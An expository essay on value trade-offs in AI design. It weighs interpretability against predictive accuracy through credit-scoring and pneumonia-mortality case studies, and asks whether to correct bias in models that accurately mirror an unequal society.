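# Value trade-offs in AI design: explainability against performance, and whether to correct bias that mirrors society

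## What a value trade-off in AI design is

A value trade-off in artificial intelligence (AI) design is a choice in which getting more of one thing people value means getting less of another. For instance, stronger privacy can make a system less accurate, and more convenience can cause people to lose skills they used to practise. A system's stakeholders (the people who build it, pay for it, use it or live with its results) often disagree about how much of one value to give up for another. Two recurring dilemmas are whether to accept a less accurate system because people can understand it, and whether to correct an output that is biased but matches society as it stands.

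Both trade-offs can come up in a single meeting. Suppose a lender wants a model that estimates how likely each applicant for a personal loan is to default. The engineer has tried several designs and favours the most accurate, which combines the outputs of several thousand small decision trees. The head of lending wants fewer bad loans and no lawsuits. An official from the financial regulator wants the lender to give every refused applicant the real reason. Also at the meeting is a single mother whom the lender refused last year. She wants a reason she could dispute, and she wants to know whether the model will rate her a higher risk because women in the lender's records have defaulted more often than men.

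Nobody can read several thousand decision trees, so the official and the engineer already disagree. The applicant's question about women raises a separate disagreement. The engineer replies that the records are correct and that a model that ignored the pattern would predict less accurately. The applicant doesn't dispute the records, but she objects to the lender's proposal to act on them.

### Performance and explanation

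Performance is how well a system does its set task. For a model that sorts cases into classes, the simplest measure is accuracy, which *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) defines as the number of correct classifications divided by the total number. Developers usually measure accuracy on cases kept out of training, since a model can do well on its training cases by memorising them.

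Accuracy can make a lending model look better than it is. If 8 borrowers in 100 default, a model that approves everyone is right 92% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a borrower who defaults) above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

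An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow. For example, a lender's scorecard adds points for income, years in a job and payments made on time, and the lender refuses anyone below a set total. A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because they are too complex or because the owner keeps them secret. The Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* (2019) warns against treating complexity and secrecy as the same problem, because they call for different remedies. Publishing a secret scorecard would let people follow it, but publishing a model made of several thousand decision trees would help almost nobody.

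The engineer offers to keep the trees and use a separate method to explain each refusal. This is a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after a black box's output and from outside the model. One common method is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box, and take the reasons from the surrogate. The original model is unchanged, so it loses no accuracy. But as Sanderson and colleagues note, the explanation may not reflect what the original model did. A refusal letter could cite a short job history because that was the surrogate's reason, even if the trees refused the application for another reason. The official asked for the real reason and might get only a plausible one.

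The remaining option is to lend using a model people can read. It may predict less accurately, but readability and accuracy don't exclude each other, and designers can adjust the balance by making a model more or less complex. Any loss of accuracy has to be measured, and researchers have done so in credit scoring, among other fields.

### Two meanings of bias

Statistical bias is a systematic gap between a system's outputs and the facts it is meant to estimate. In law and social psychology, "bias" suggests prejudice against a group. The Nuffield Foundation report points out that a dataset with no statistical bias can still encode social bias.

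In an invented example, the engineer tests the model on 2,000 past borrowers, half of them men and half women. It predicts an average default risk of 6% for the men and 10% for the women. These predictions exactly match the groups' base rates (a base rate is how common an outcome is in a group), since 60 of the men and 100 of the women defaulted. The average prediction is neither too high nor too low for either sex, so the model has no statistical bias on this test. The lender then sets a cut-off that would have approved 800 of the men and 700 of the women.

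The applicant can accept every one of these numbers and still object. Suppose the whole difference comes from single parents, most of them women, who miss payments when a child falls ill and they lose a week's pay. The model has described their situation correctly. By refusing more of them, the lender adds to it. Outputs that match present society, including its inequalities, show status quo bias. (Psychologists use the same phrase for a preference for leaving things unchanged, which is a separate matter.)

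Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, use the term historical bias for unwanted patterns in the world that reach a model even through perfectly measured data. They also warn that most statistical checks for bias compare a model's outputs with the recorded outcomes and treat the record as correct. Suppose the engineer had trained the model on loan officers' past approvals instead of on repayments, and the officers had favoured men. The model could then make equally few errors for both sexes and pass the check, because copying the officers' decisions would count as correct. Passing would show only that the model is as biased as the world it came from.

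Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum described this way for bias to enter a system in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They called a system biased only if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly, which makes a moral judgement part of the definition. They also distinguished three sources of bias. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes that predate the system, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias appears only once people use the system. Someone can introduce pre-existing bias deliberately, but it can also enter unnoticed despite good intentions, as it did in the lender's case. An auditor would find no mistake in the engineer's code.

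If the lender decides to act, it will need a bias correction, which is a deliberate change to the data, the model or the output so that groups fare differently from what the raw data imply. It could, for example, relax the cut-off for women until the model approves 800 of them too. Either choice may raise legal questions about disparate impact, where a rule or system is neutral on its face but has worse results for a protected group. A rule of thumb for spotting this in US hiring is that one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the other's. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) traces the rule to federal guidelines of 1978. The lender's rates are 70% and 80%, a ratio of 0.875, so it would pass this test, but that doesn't settle whether the applicant was treated fairly.

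### Whether the data show people as they are

The engineer and the applicant reach opposite verdicts on the same 800 and 700. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces such disagreements to assumptions that people rarely state. It describes a decision as moving through three "spaces". The construct space holds the qualities the decision-maker would like to judge, such as a person's real ability to repay. The observed space holds what the decision-maker can measure, such as a credit history. The decision space holds the outcomes. In the paper's example, a college wants to admit students with grit but has only a score from a questionnaire about grit.

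Nobody can look into the construct space, so anyone who wants to call a decision fair has to assume something about it. One assumption is "what you see is what you get": the data show people as they are. In mathematical form, take any two people p and q. Let d(p, q) be how far apart they really are for the purpose at hand, and d′(p, q) how far apart their records are. The assumption is that

|d(p, q) − d′(p, q)| ≤ ε

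for every pair, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

The rival assumption, "we're all equal", holds that every group has nearly the same spread of qualities in the construct space. On this assumption, if the records of two groups differ much more than their qualities do, the process that produced the records must have widened the gap. Friedler and colleagues call this distortion structural bias. They cite research on the SAT, the US college admissions test, which found that verbal questions worked differently for African-American test-takers. This put in doubt whether the scores measured their ability.

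If the lender's data show people as they are, the gap of 100 approvals reflects a real difference in risk. Relaxing the cut-off for women would then mean refusing a man and approving a woman with the same chance of default, which breaks the rule that similar people should get similar treatment. If the groups are alike underneath, the 10% default rate in the women's records is a distortion. Equal approval rates then correct for it, and the uncorrected model discriminates. Friedler and colleagues prove versions of both results and conclude that no method is safe under both assumptions. Even under the first assumption, similar people can be treated differently, because a yes-or-no decision needs a cut-off and two nearly identical applicants can fall on either side of it.

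Both assumptions may be wrong. Suppose the true default rate is 8% for women and 6% for men, but distorted records put the women's rate at 10%. Leaving the model alone would then penalise women for a difference that comes partly from the records. Equalising approval rates would overcorrect and disadvantage men who really are better risks. Better data would narrow the dispute, but often no such data exist. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of reoffending: if the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, the recorded rates will differ even where the true rates are equal, and the true rates typically cannot be measured.

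"We're all equal" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the groups are equal now, or that they are unequal now for reasons outside their control and the decision-maker should treat them as equal anyway. Friedler and colleagues noticed this but kept a single axiom because the mathematics is the same in both cases. Hertweck and colleagues think the difference is too morally important to ignore, and they separate a person's potential at birth from the abilities that person later develops. Bias can enter as potential develops into ability ("life's bias") or when someone measures the ability (measurement bias).

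A loan example from Reuben Binns illustrates this. In the example, women's records show worse repayment than men's. Lenders may have been more lenient towards men and let them pay late without recording it. That is measurement bias, and the engineer should want to remove it as much as the applicant does, since a model that learns from false records is also less accurate. Another possibility is that women are more often single parents and find it harder to repay. In that case the records are true, correcting for them may cost the lender money, and the case for doing so has to rest on a view of justice.

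Views differ on which inequalities are unjust. Luck egalitarians, who hold that inequalities are unjust when people are not responsible for them, would correct many. Others hold that some unchosen advantages, such as having had parents who read bedtime stories, are not unjust. Hertweck and colleagues use counterexamples to argue that equal approval rates are not always right, even when groups have equal potential and their circumstances are unjust. So an organisation that knows what caused a gap still has to decide whether to correct it.

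### Why lists of principles do not settle it

The lender might turn to a code of ethics. Companies, professional bodies and governments published many from 2017 on, and under most of them, AI should serve the common good, do no harm and respect values such as fairness, privacy and autonomy. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, argue that such lists cannot guide action until people face the conflicts between the principles, partly because the terms are vague. Everyone involved in the lender's decision supports fairness, but the engineer and the applicant mean opposite things by it, and phrases like "the benefit of humanity" win wide agreement because they commit nobody to very much.

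Their more damaging criticism is that principles conflict when applied. A committee of the UK House of Lords had declared it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues respond that some algorithms diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors do but cannot necessarily explain themselves fully. Patients might all prefer the more accurate diagnosis. A flat ban favors explanation over accuracy and leaves the conflict unstated. They say long experience in medical ethics supports their criticism, since even the strongest defenders of principles in that field accept that a principle needs an account of how to apply it to particular cases and how to balance it against others.

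Whittlestone and colleagues accept that principles are a useful starting point, but they worry that a published list looks like the outcome of a debate that has not happened.

They also distinguish three kinds of conflict, which they explain in the Nuffield Foundation report they wrote with Kanta Dihal. In a true dilemma, the values themselves conflict, so no solution can satisfy both. Their example is Antigone, who cannot both bury her brother and obey the king. A dilemma in practice exists because of current technical limits or a lack of time or money. In a false dilemma, there is another option that people have overlooked or not looked for, as when a company announces that it must sacrifice privacy without having studied how to do the job while preserving it.

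The report classes accuracy against transparency as a dilemma in practice, because the most accurate models tend to be complex, but how far anyone has to choose between the two is an open empirical question. Some definitions of fairness, by contrast, conflict mathematically. Knowing the type of dilemma helps the lender decide whether to re-examine the supposed conflict, if the dilemma is false, or to do research or wait, if it is a dilemma in practice. But a lender that wants to start using its model this spring has to choose within today's limits, whether the dilemma is a true one or one in practice.

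### The Pareto frontier

Before choosing, the lender can at least discard any design that is worse than another in every respect. Suppose the engineer presents four models. To measure how well people understand each one, she explains it to a panel of applicants and counts how many can then predict its decision on a new case.

| Invented model | AUC | Applicants who can predict its decision |
|---|---|---|
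| Scorecard with eight questions | 0.74 | 90% |
| One decision tree with sixty branches | 0.72 | 70% |
| Forty factors, each with its own chart, added up | 0.78 | 60% |
| Several thousand trees voting | 0.80 | 15% |

The scorecard beats the single tree on both values, so anyone who cares only about these two values has no reason to pick the single tree. None of the other three designs beats another on both. They form the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one value without loss on the other. If the people at the meeting were arguing over the single tree and the thousands of voting trees, their dilemma was partly false, because the forty-factor model is nearly as accurate as the voting trees and far easier to follow. A new method can also move the frontier. For example, one with an AUC of 0.80 that 60% of applicants could follow would displace both the forty-factor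 model and the voting trees.

The best point on the frontier depends on how much understanding among applicants someone would give up for a higher AUC. Moving from the forty-factor model to the voting trees raises the AUC by 0.02, which means that out of 100 pairs of one defaulter and one reliable payer, the model ranks 80 correctly instead of 78. But 45 fewer applicants in every 100 understand how it decides. The scorecard is best for someone who would give up fewer than 7.5 percentage points of understanding for each 0.01 of AUC. Between 7.5 and 22.5 points the forty-factor model is best, and above 22.5 the voting trees are. The head of lending and the applicant could agree on every figure in the table and still be at opposite ends of that range in how much understanding they would give up.

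A similar chart for the dilemma about bias, with the gap in approvals between men and women on one axis, has a further weakness because its accuracy figures come from the lender's records. Anyone who thinks the records distort the truth about women will say that the chart overstates how much accuracy is lost by correcting the bias, and may doubt that any real accuracy is lost. The engineer and the applicant would have to agree about the data before they could agree on where the frontier lies.

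Whittlestone and colleagues accept that weighing costs and benefits can be part of settling a trade-off, but not that it is enough. Asking each stakeholder for a rate of exchange between values, putting everything on one scale and picking the highest total is difficult because values are vague and hard to quantify, and the numbers often hide value judgements. In the engineer's panel, for example, the table covers whether an explanation helps an applicant predict the model's next decision but leaves out whether it helps them contest the last one, which they might also want. Whittlestone and colleagues describe the choice as a political one that needs extensive public engagement, and citizens' juries are one way of trying to provide it.

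## The pneumonia risk model that was wrong about asthma

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh compared models that estimated which pneumonia patients would die, much as the hypothetical lender compared its models by AUC and by how many applicants could understand them. They found that a model could predict well for past patients and still be dangerous to use on new ones, so they chose a simpler model.

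### Choosing who could go home

The project aimed to save money without harming patients. Pneumonia accounted for more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, and the researchers wanted to find the patients who could safely have stayed at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the tool they had in mind, which a doctor would consult when unsure whether to admit someone. Ideally it would need only a few facts about the patient and be simple enough to work out on paper, so the researchers had a practical reason to want a simple model anyway.

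Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight models on the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352 others. All 14,199 were adults admitted to 78 American hospitals, and about 11% of them died. The models used up to 46 facts about each patient, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma, to estimate the patient's chance of dying. They included logistic regression (which adds up a weighted score), a neural network with about 600 adjustable weights, and a program that learned if-then rules.

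The team used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of them had died. When each model selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died. Across the whole range the team examined, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The team would have needed at least 27,000 patients to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any one of the other models, and more than two million for some of them.

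The AUC figures come from later papers. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project, reports that the neural network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records. It also quotes a much wider gap, 0.86 against 0.77, from a second dataset of 2,287 patients. There the models predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care.

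Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, report an AUC of 0.863 for the best neural network and 0.774 for logistic regression. That gap exaggerates how much worse a readable model has to perform. A set of 35 if-then rules reached 0.851, and the difference between it and the neural network could have been due to chance. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 when trained on fewer patients, and the team suspected that their method of selecting variables had caused the drop.

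### How asthma came to look protective

From one of the datasets, the rule-learning program learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die from pneumonia than other patients. The pattern in the records was real, though it looked absurd because asthma is a disease of the airways. As Caruana and colleagues explain, patients with a history of asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients in general. The 46 facts included asthma but not intensive care, so the program associated the lower death rate with asthma rather than with the treatment.

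Suppose, using invented numbers, that 11 in 100 pneumonia patients die overall. Of 100 patients with asthma, 20 would die if they stayed at home, but intensive care reduces that to 5. The records contain only the 5 deaths, so a model trained on them gives a patient with asthma a 5% risk. That estimate is correct for someone who will get intensive care. But if a hospital uses it to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma will be among the first to go, and without intensive care their risk rises to 20%.

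Testing the model on new cases from the same records would not reveal this error. The test patients had received the same kind of care, so a low risk estimate for asthma counted as correct. A model that predicted the risk these patients would have faced at home would have scored worse. The neural network's AUC accurately measured how well it ranked past patients under past treatment, but it made the model look more useful for changing that treatment than it would be.

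Cooper and colleagues acknowledged the weak point in 1997. Their database covered only hospital patients, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for asthma patients. Ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, but the team considered this unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home.

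### Why the team passed over the neural network

Deleting a bad rule from a list is easy. The neural network had learned from the same kind of records and must have picked up the same pattern, but nobody could find it among the weights. The researchers still had ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients or removing asthma from the inputs.

The team worried about the errors they had not found. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnancy. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending pregnant patients home. The team therefore decided to use only models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model's weight for asthma was also wrong, but anyone could see that it was negative and change it to zero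 or a positive number.

This account of the decision dates from two decades later. The 1997 paper contains a milder criticism, that it is hard to inspect a trained network or add medical knowledge to it. In 2005 many of the same researchers, including Caruana, were still arguing for the highest possible predictive performance. Cooper and colleagues estimated that the best network would have admitted 42.6% of their test patients, while doctors had admitted 59.2%. They estimated the saving across American emergency departments at about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars.

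The network also looked safe. It would have sent 394 patients home, 5 of whom had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent 280 home, and 5 of those patients also had one. But doctors had treated 132 of the network's 394 in hospital, and the comparison assumes that those patients would have done equally well without that care. The paper acknowledges this assumption and calls its results preliminary. If the assumption were true, refusing to use the network would have kept people in hospital who didn't need to be there.

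### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients in 2015 with generalized additive models. Logistic regression normally gives each feature one weight, so that each extra degree of temperature, say, changes the score by the same amount. A generalized additive model gives each feature a curve instead, so risk can be flat across normal temperatures and then climb steeply with a high fever. The version they used also has a few terms that depend on two features at once:

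g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the patient's predicted chance of death, p. The function g turns it into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is a baseline that is the same for every patient, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is the term for features i and j together, which a doctor can view as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 pairs.

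Take an invented patient, aged 30, who has pneumonia and asthma. The doctor reads one number off each curve and adds them up.

| Term | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 |
| Age 30 | −0.3 |
| Asthma | −0.5 |
| Breathing rate slightly raised | −0.3 |
| Temperature 38°C | −0.2 |
| Blood tests normal | −0.6 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.1 |
| Total | −4.0 |

The formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁴) converts the total into a risk of 1.8%. If the hospital sends home everyone below 2%, this patient goes home. But the doctor can see that asthma has lowered the score, and can change only that term. Setting it to zero gives a total of −3.5 and a risk of 2.9%, so the patient stays. Setting it to +0.5 gives a total of −3.0 and a risk of 4.7%.

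The size of the correction is a matter of judgement, because the records don't show what would happen to these patients at home. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing such models, sets the asthma term to zero and calls this a conservative edit, since asthma may well raise the risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding the missing information about care and retraining the model. The retrained model would probably show asthma raising the risk, but only if enough patients with asthma had received ordinary care for it to learn from.

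The readable model lost no accuracy in this comparison. Its AUC was 0.858, or 0.854 without the pairs. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and two opaque methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.846 and 0.849. Caruana and colleagues did not retrain the neural network, but its earlier lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it roughly level with the readable model.

The method's descendants are called explainable boosting machines. To build one, a program cycles through the features many times. For each feature, it fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors and adds the result to that feature's curve. It repeats the process on different samples of the data and averages the curves. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) lists benchmark results against XGBoost, a widely used opaque method. Explainable boosting machines had an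 AUC of 0.928 against XGBoost's 0.927 for predicting income, 0.981 for both in detecting card fraud, and 0.898 against 0.851 for heart disease. These figures come from the documentation of the software that implements explainable boosting machines, but the paper's own runs gave similar values for them. The results fit the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that simple models do as well as complex ones for many problems with data in tables.

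Even these models can be hard to read. A second model by Caruana and colleagues, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. That was too many for anyone to check carefully, so the paper shows the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients. The detail that makes the curves accurate can also make them tiring to read. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) had 57 people rate the mental effort of reading such curves, using 144 plots, and found that the number of kinks in a curve was a practical predictor of that effort. In the pneumonia study, smoother curves missed detail and lowered accuracy to near that of logistic regression.

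### Other ways to catch the error

In a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, and said it would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. The asthma case shows that a high AUC is not enough to make a model safe, but it does not show that reading the model is the only way to do so.

One alternative is to examine how the records were produced. Anyone who drew a causal diagram would have put treatment between asthma and death, and might then have asked whether doctors treated some groups differently. This requires no access to the model's workings, but someone has to think of asthma or compare treatment across every group in the data. Software does not do this automatically. Two of the eight methods in the 1997 study came from research on discovering causes, but the team used them to predict deaths under existing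 care, not to estimate the effects of changing that care.

A readable model doesn't supply the causal explanation either. The asthma curve shows that the predicted risk falls, but a person has to work out why. The 2015 model also predicted a sudden rise in risk at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether doctors treated the very old differently or the jump was an accident of the data. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies such models to genetic sequences, recommends finding where a curve changes and checking how many cases support the change. That helps with accidents of the data, but the asthma pattern came from how patients were treated, so more patients treated the same way would only have made it look more certain.

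The other alternative, proposed by Cooper and colleagues, is a trial that randomly assigns some doctors to receive the model's advice and others to work without it. If the advised doctors' patients did at least as well and more of them stayed at home, that would be evidence for the model. Such a trial measures what happens when people use the model, which cannot be learned from past records, and it works just as well for a black box. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors who saw a mortality model's output used fewer hospital resources, without harm to patients.

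Even so, a trial could miss the asthma error. Suppose each arm has 900 patients, 30 with asthma, and the doctors advised by the model send 10 of their 30 home. At the invented risks used earlier, that would cause one or two extra deaths on top of about 100. The researchers would notice the error only if they had planned to count patients with asthma separately, and only after people had died. Reading the model first is easier and safer, and it can help the researchers decide which groups to watch.

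### Whether people notice errors in readable models

All of this assumes that people who look at a readable model will see what is wrong with it. The Pittsburgh group did spot the asthma rule, although the rule sets in the 1997 study contained about 200 rules on average. But the 2015 model showed the same suspicious pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues say that the original project recognised neither, and they suspect the same cause, early and aggressive treatment. Experts using readable models had therefore found one of three probable dangers.

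*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments that tested the assumption with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some could see the model's weights and others saw a black box, but the predictions were identical. Two of the apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

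People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than the other groups did. In the first experiment, they were also less likely to correct the model on the unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the last experiment, this difference nearly disappeared among participants who also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual.

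Explanations added to opaque models can also distract people. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) reports an experiment in which people tried to guess the incorrect label an image classifier had given. They were right 73% of the time without a visual explanation and 63% of the time with one.

These experiments are more relevant to a doctor using a model during a shift than to a team inspecting it beforehand. The apartment model's weights were reasonable, and the participants had to notice that one apartment was unlike the rest. The asthma error was in the model itself, and experts with time to look could find it without reviewing any patient's case. A hospital needs people to do both, and evidence that people are poor at noticing unusual cases doesn't show that they are poor at finding errors in a model.

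Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, also question how far such results apply to hospitals. Participants are seldom experts and have little at stake. They have also never used the model before, so some of their confusion may fade with practice. Grote and Buchholz also cite a 2024 study in which people using readable models became overconfident in plainly wrong predictions, and call for studies that follow users over time.

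In one of the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the price before they saw the model. Those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A hospital could try the same precaution by having doctors write down their own estimate of a patient's risk before they look at the model's.

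## Credit scores and kidney offers: what an interpretable model costs in accuracy

Caruana's additive model for pneumonia was readable without losing accuracy. Statisticians have argued since 2001 about how often that happens, and much of the argument concerns credit scoring, where companies have sold readable models since the 1960s.

### Breiman's dilemma and Hoadley's scorecard

Leo Breiman helped develop decision trees, which a person can read from top to bottom, and then random forests, which combine the votes of a hundred or so trees. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He called the conflict between interpretability and accuracy the Occam dilemma, and advised pursuing accuracy first and then trying to understand the model.

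He had compared the two methods on ten datasets, and the forest made fewer errors on all of them, though the gain varied widely. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters of the alphabet, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% in predicting diabetes.

The journal printed a comment by Bruce Hoadley, a researcher at the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac. The company's scorecards gave a set number of points for each range of a characteristic, so they were additive models with steps instead of smooth curves. Clients insisted on being able to read them, and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve them.

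Hoadley had tried to improve on these scorecards and built what he called the Fat Scorecard, which used 27 characteristics and 162 weights. He added adjustments for combinations of characteristics, but none of them helped. The Fat Scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had earlier trained on the same data. It also beat a thinner, more traditional scorecard on samples taken one, two and three years later.

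This was one dataset, from a company that sold scorecards, and Hoadley gave no accuracy figures. He said he couldn't claim the result would hold for every dataset. A list of 162 weights is also much harder to take in than the eight questions on the scorecard in the first section's invented example. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes this reply and says Breiman was wrong, because Hoadley's result is the norm.

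Other evidence from credit favours Breiman. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues, who tried 41 methods on several credit datasets and found that methods combining many models gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, enough for a lender to notice. But the benchmark tested standard methods, so it doesn't show how well Hoadley's colleagues could have done with the same data and a few months to build a scorecard.

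In 2018 FICO, formerly Fair Isaac, ran a public contest. It released anonymised records of homeowners who had applied for credit secured on their homes, and asked competitors to build a black box that predicted repayment and then explain it. Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University found that a black box was barely more accurate than an interpretable model on these records, so it entered an interpretable model instead, and FICO gave the entry a special award. Rudin and Joanna Radin described the contest in a 2019 paper, "Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?" Rudin cites two later studies of FICO data that also found no trade-off, though she co-wrote both.

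### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin had made the general case earlier in 2019, in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, an interpretable model usually loses little accuracy in high-stakes settings, and anyone who says otherwise should have to prove it.

The argument begins with the weakness of post-hoc explanations. If a simple explanation matched the black box in every case, a lender could use the explanation as its model instead. So an explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere, and the applicant can't tell whether it is wrong about her case. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, raise the same problem with methods that approximate a black box near a single case. Users typically don't know how accurate the approximation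 is or how far from that case it holds.

Researchers can measure an explanation method's error by applying it to a model whose workings they already know. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports such a test of two popular methods: LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case at a time, and SHAP, which divides each prediction among its input features. LIME's list of the ten most influential features overlapped poorly with the true list, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 1 means identical, and larger samples did not fix this. A general-purpose version of SHAP came closer as the sample grew. Credit scoring adds a further difficulty because defaults are rare, and *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) cites a finding that LIME and SHAP explanations of credit scores become less stable as one outcome becomes rarer.

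The next part of the argument concerns the number of good models. Breiman had noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and he named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories about one crime. There are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 variables out of 30, for example, and many of the resulting equations will have errors within 1% of the best. The set of all such models is the Rashomon set:

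R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the model with the lowest error, and ε is the extra error someone will tolerate, such as one percentage point.

Rudin explains why a large Rashomon set should contain a simple model:

1. Outcomes are noisy. Two borrowers with identical records can turn out differently because one of them loses a job, and no model can predict that from the records.
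2. Noise makes complex models do worse on new cases, since they learn accidents of the training data. The analyst has to restrict the search to less complex models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.
3. If the set is large enough, it contains whole neighbourhoods of similar models. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones, so a neighbourhood of complicated curves will often have a smoother, simpler curve somewhere inside it.
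4. That simpler model is in the Rashomon set too, so its error is within ε of the best.

This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee one for any particular dataset. The set of accurate models has to be large, and the simple class has to be flexible enough to come close to the complex one. Part of the disagreement with Breiman is over what "simple" means. Rudin includes additive models and carefully optimised trees, and she thinks he had in mind only linear models and the trees that CART, his 1984 method, could build.

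The Rashomon effect also makes surrogate models less trustworthy. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) examines an audit of Amazon's product recommendations that relied on surrogates because outsiders could not see the original model. Several surrogates predicted with similar accuracy but disagreed about which features mattered most, so explaining one of them could misdescribe Amazon's model. A readable model avoids this problem because the reasons it shows are the ones that decided the case. Even so, two lenders with equally accurate scorecards might refuse the same applicant for different reasons.

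### When a simple model is missing or hard to build

Rudin's argument depends on the data being noisy, and some tasks have almost no noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complex model can keep becoming more accurate, and Rudin accepts that very large neural networks dominate work on images and language. A simple model of raw pixels would not help much anyway, because a weight on one pixel means nothing to a reader. Breiman's results fit this distinction only in part. The forest improved most on tasks such as recognising letters and little on diabetes, but it also cut the error rate on a breast cancer dataset from 5.9% to 2.9%.

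Schwartz and colleagues tried a compromise on photographs of birds. A neural network identified concepts that people understand in each photograph, and a decision tree used them to name the species or passed difficult cases to a black box. The combination was as accurate as an opaque alternative, and the tree decided 57% of the cases itself. The step from pixels to concepts remained opaque, so a reader could check how the tree used the concepts but not whether the network had assigned the right ones.

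Even where a good simple model exists, finding it takes work. In Hoadley's simplified example, Fair Isaac began with 24 numbers per customer, the monthly bills and payments for a year. Its staff turned them into hundreds of more useful measures, such as how often in the last six months the customer had been more than two months behind, and kept about 100. Hoadley joked about a "Ping-Pong theorem" in which Breiman could beat Fair Isaac's best model if he knew how well it performed, and Fair Isaac could then build a scorecard that beat his. A small lender may lack both the staff for this work and a rival's result to aim at.

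The effort of building an interpretable model can also lead to better data. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires in New York, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped her team correct the data.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (January 2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead and one old method was clearly behind. The others had no stable order, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't predict which would do best, so it is hard to know in advance which method to use. The benchmark included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable one.

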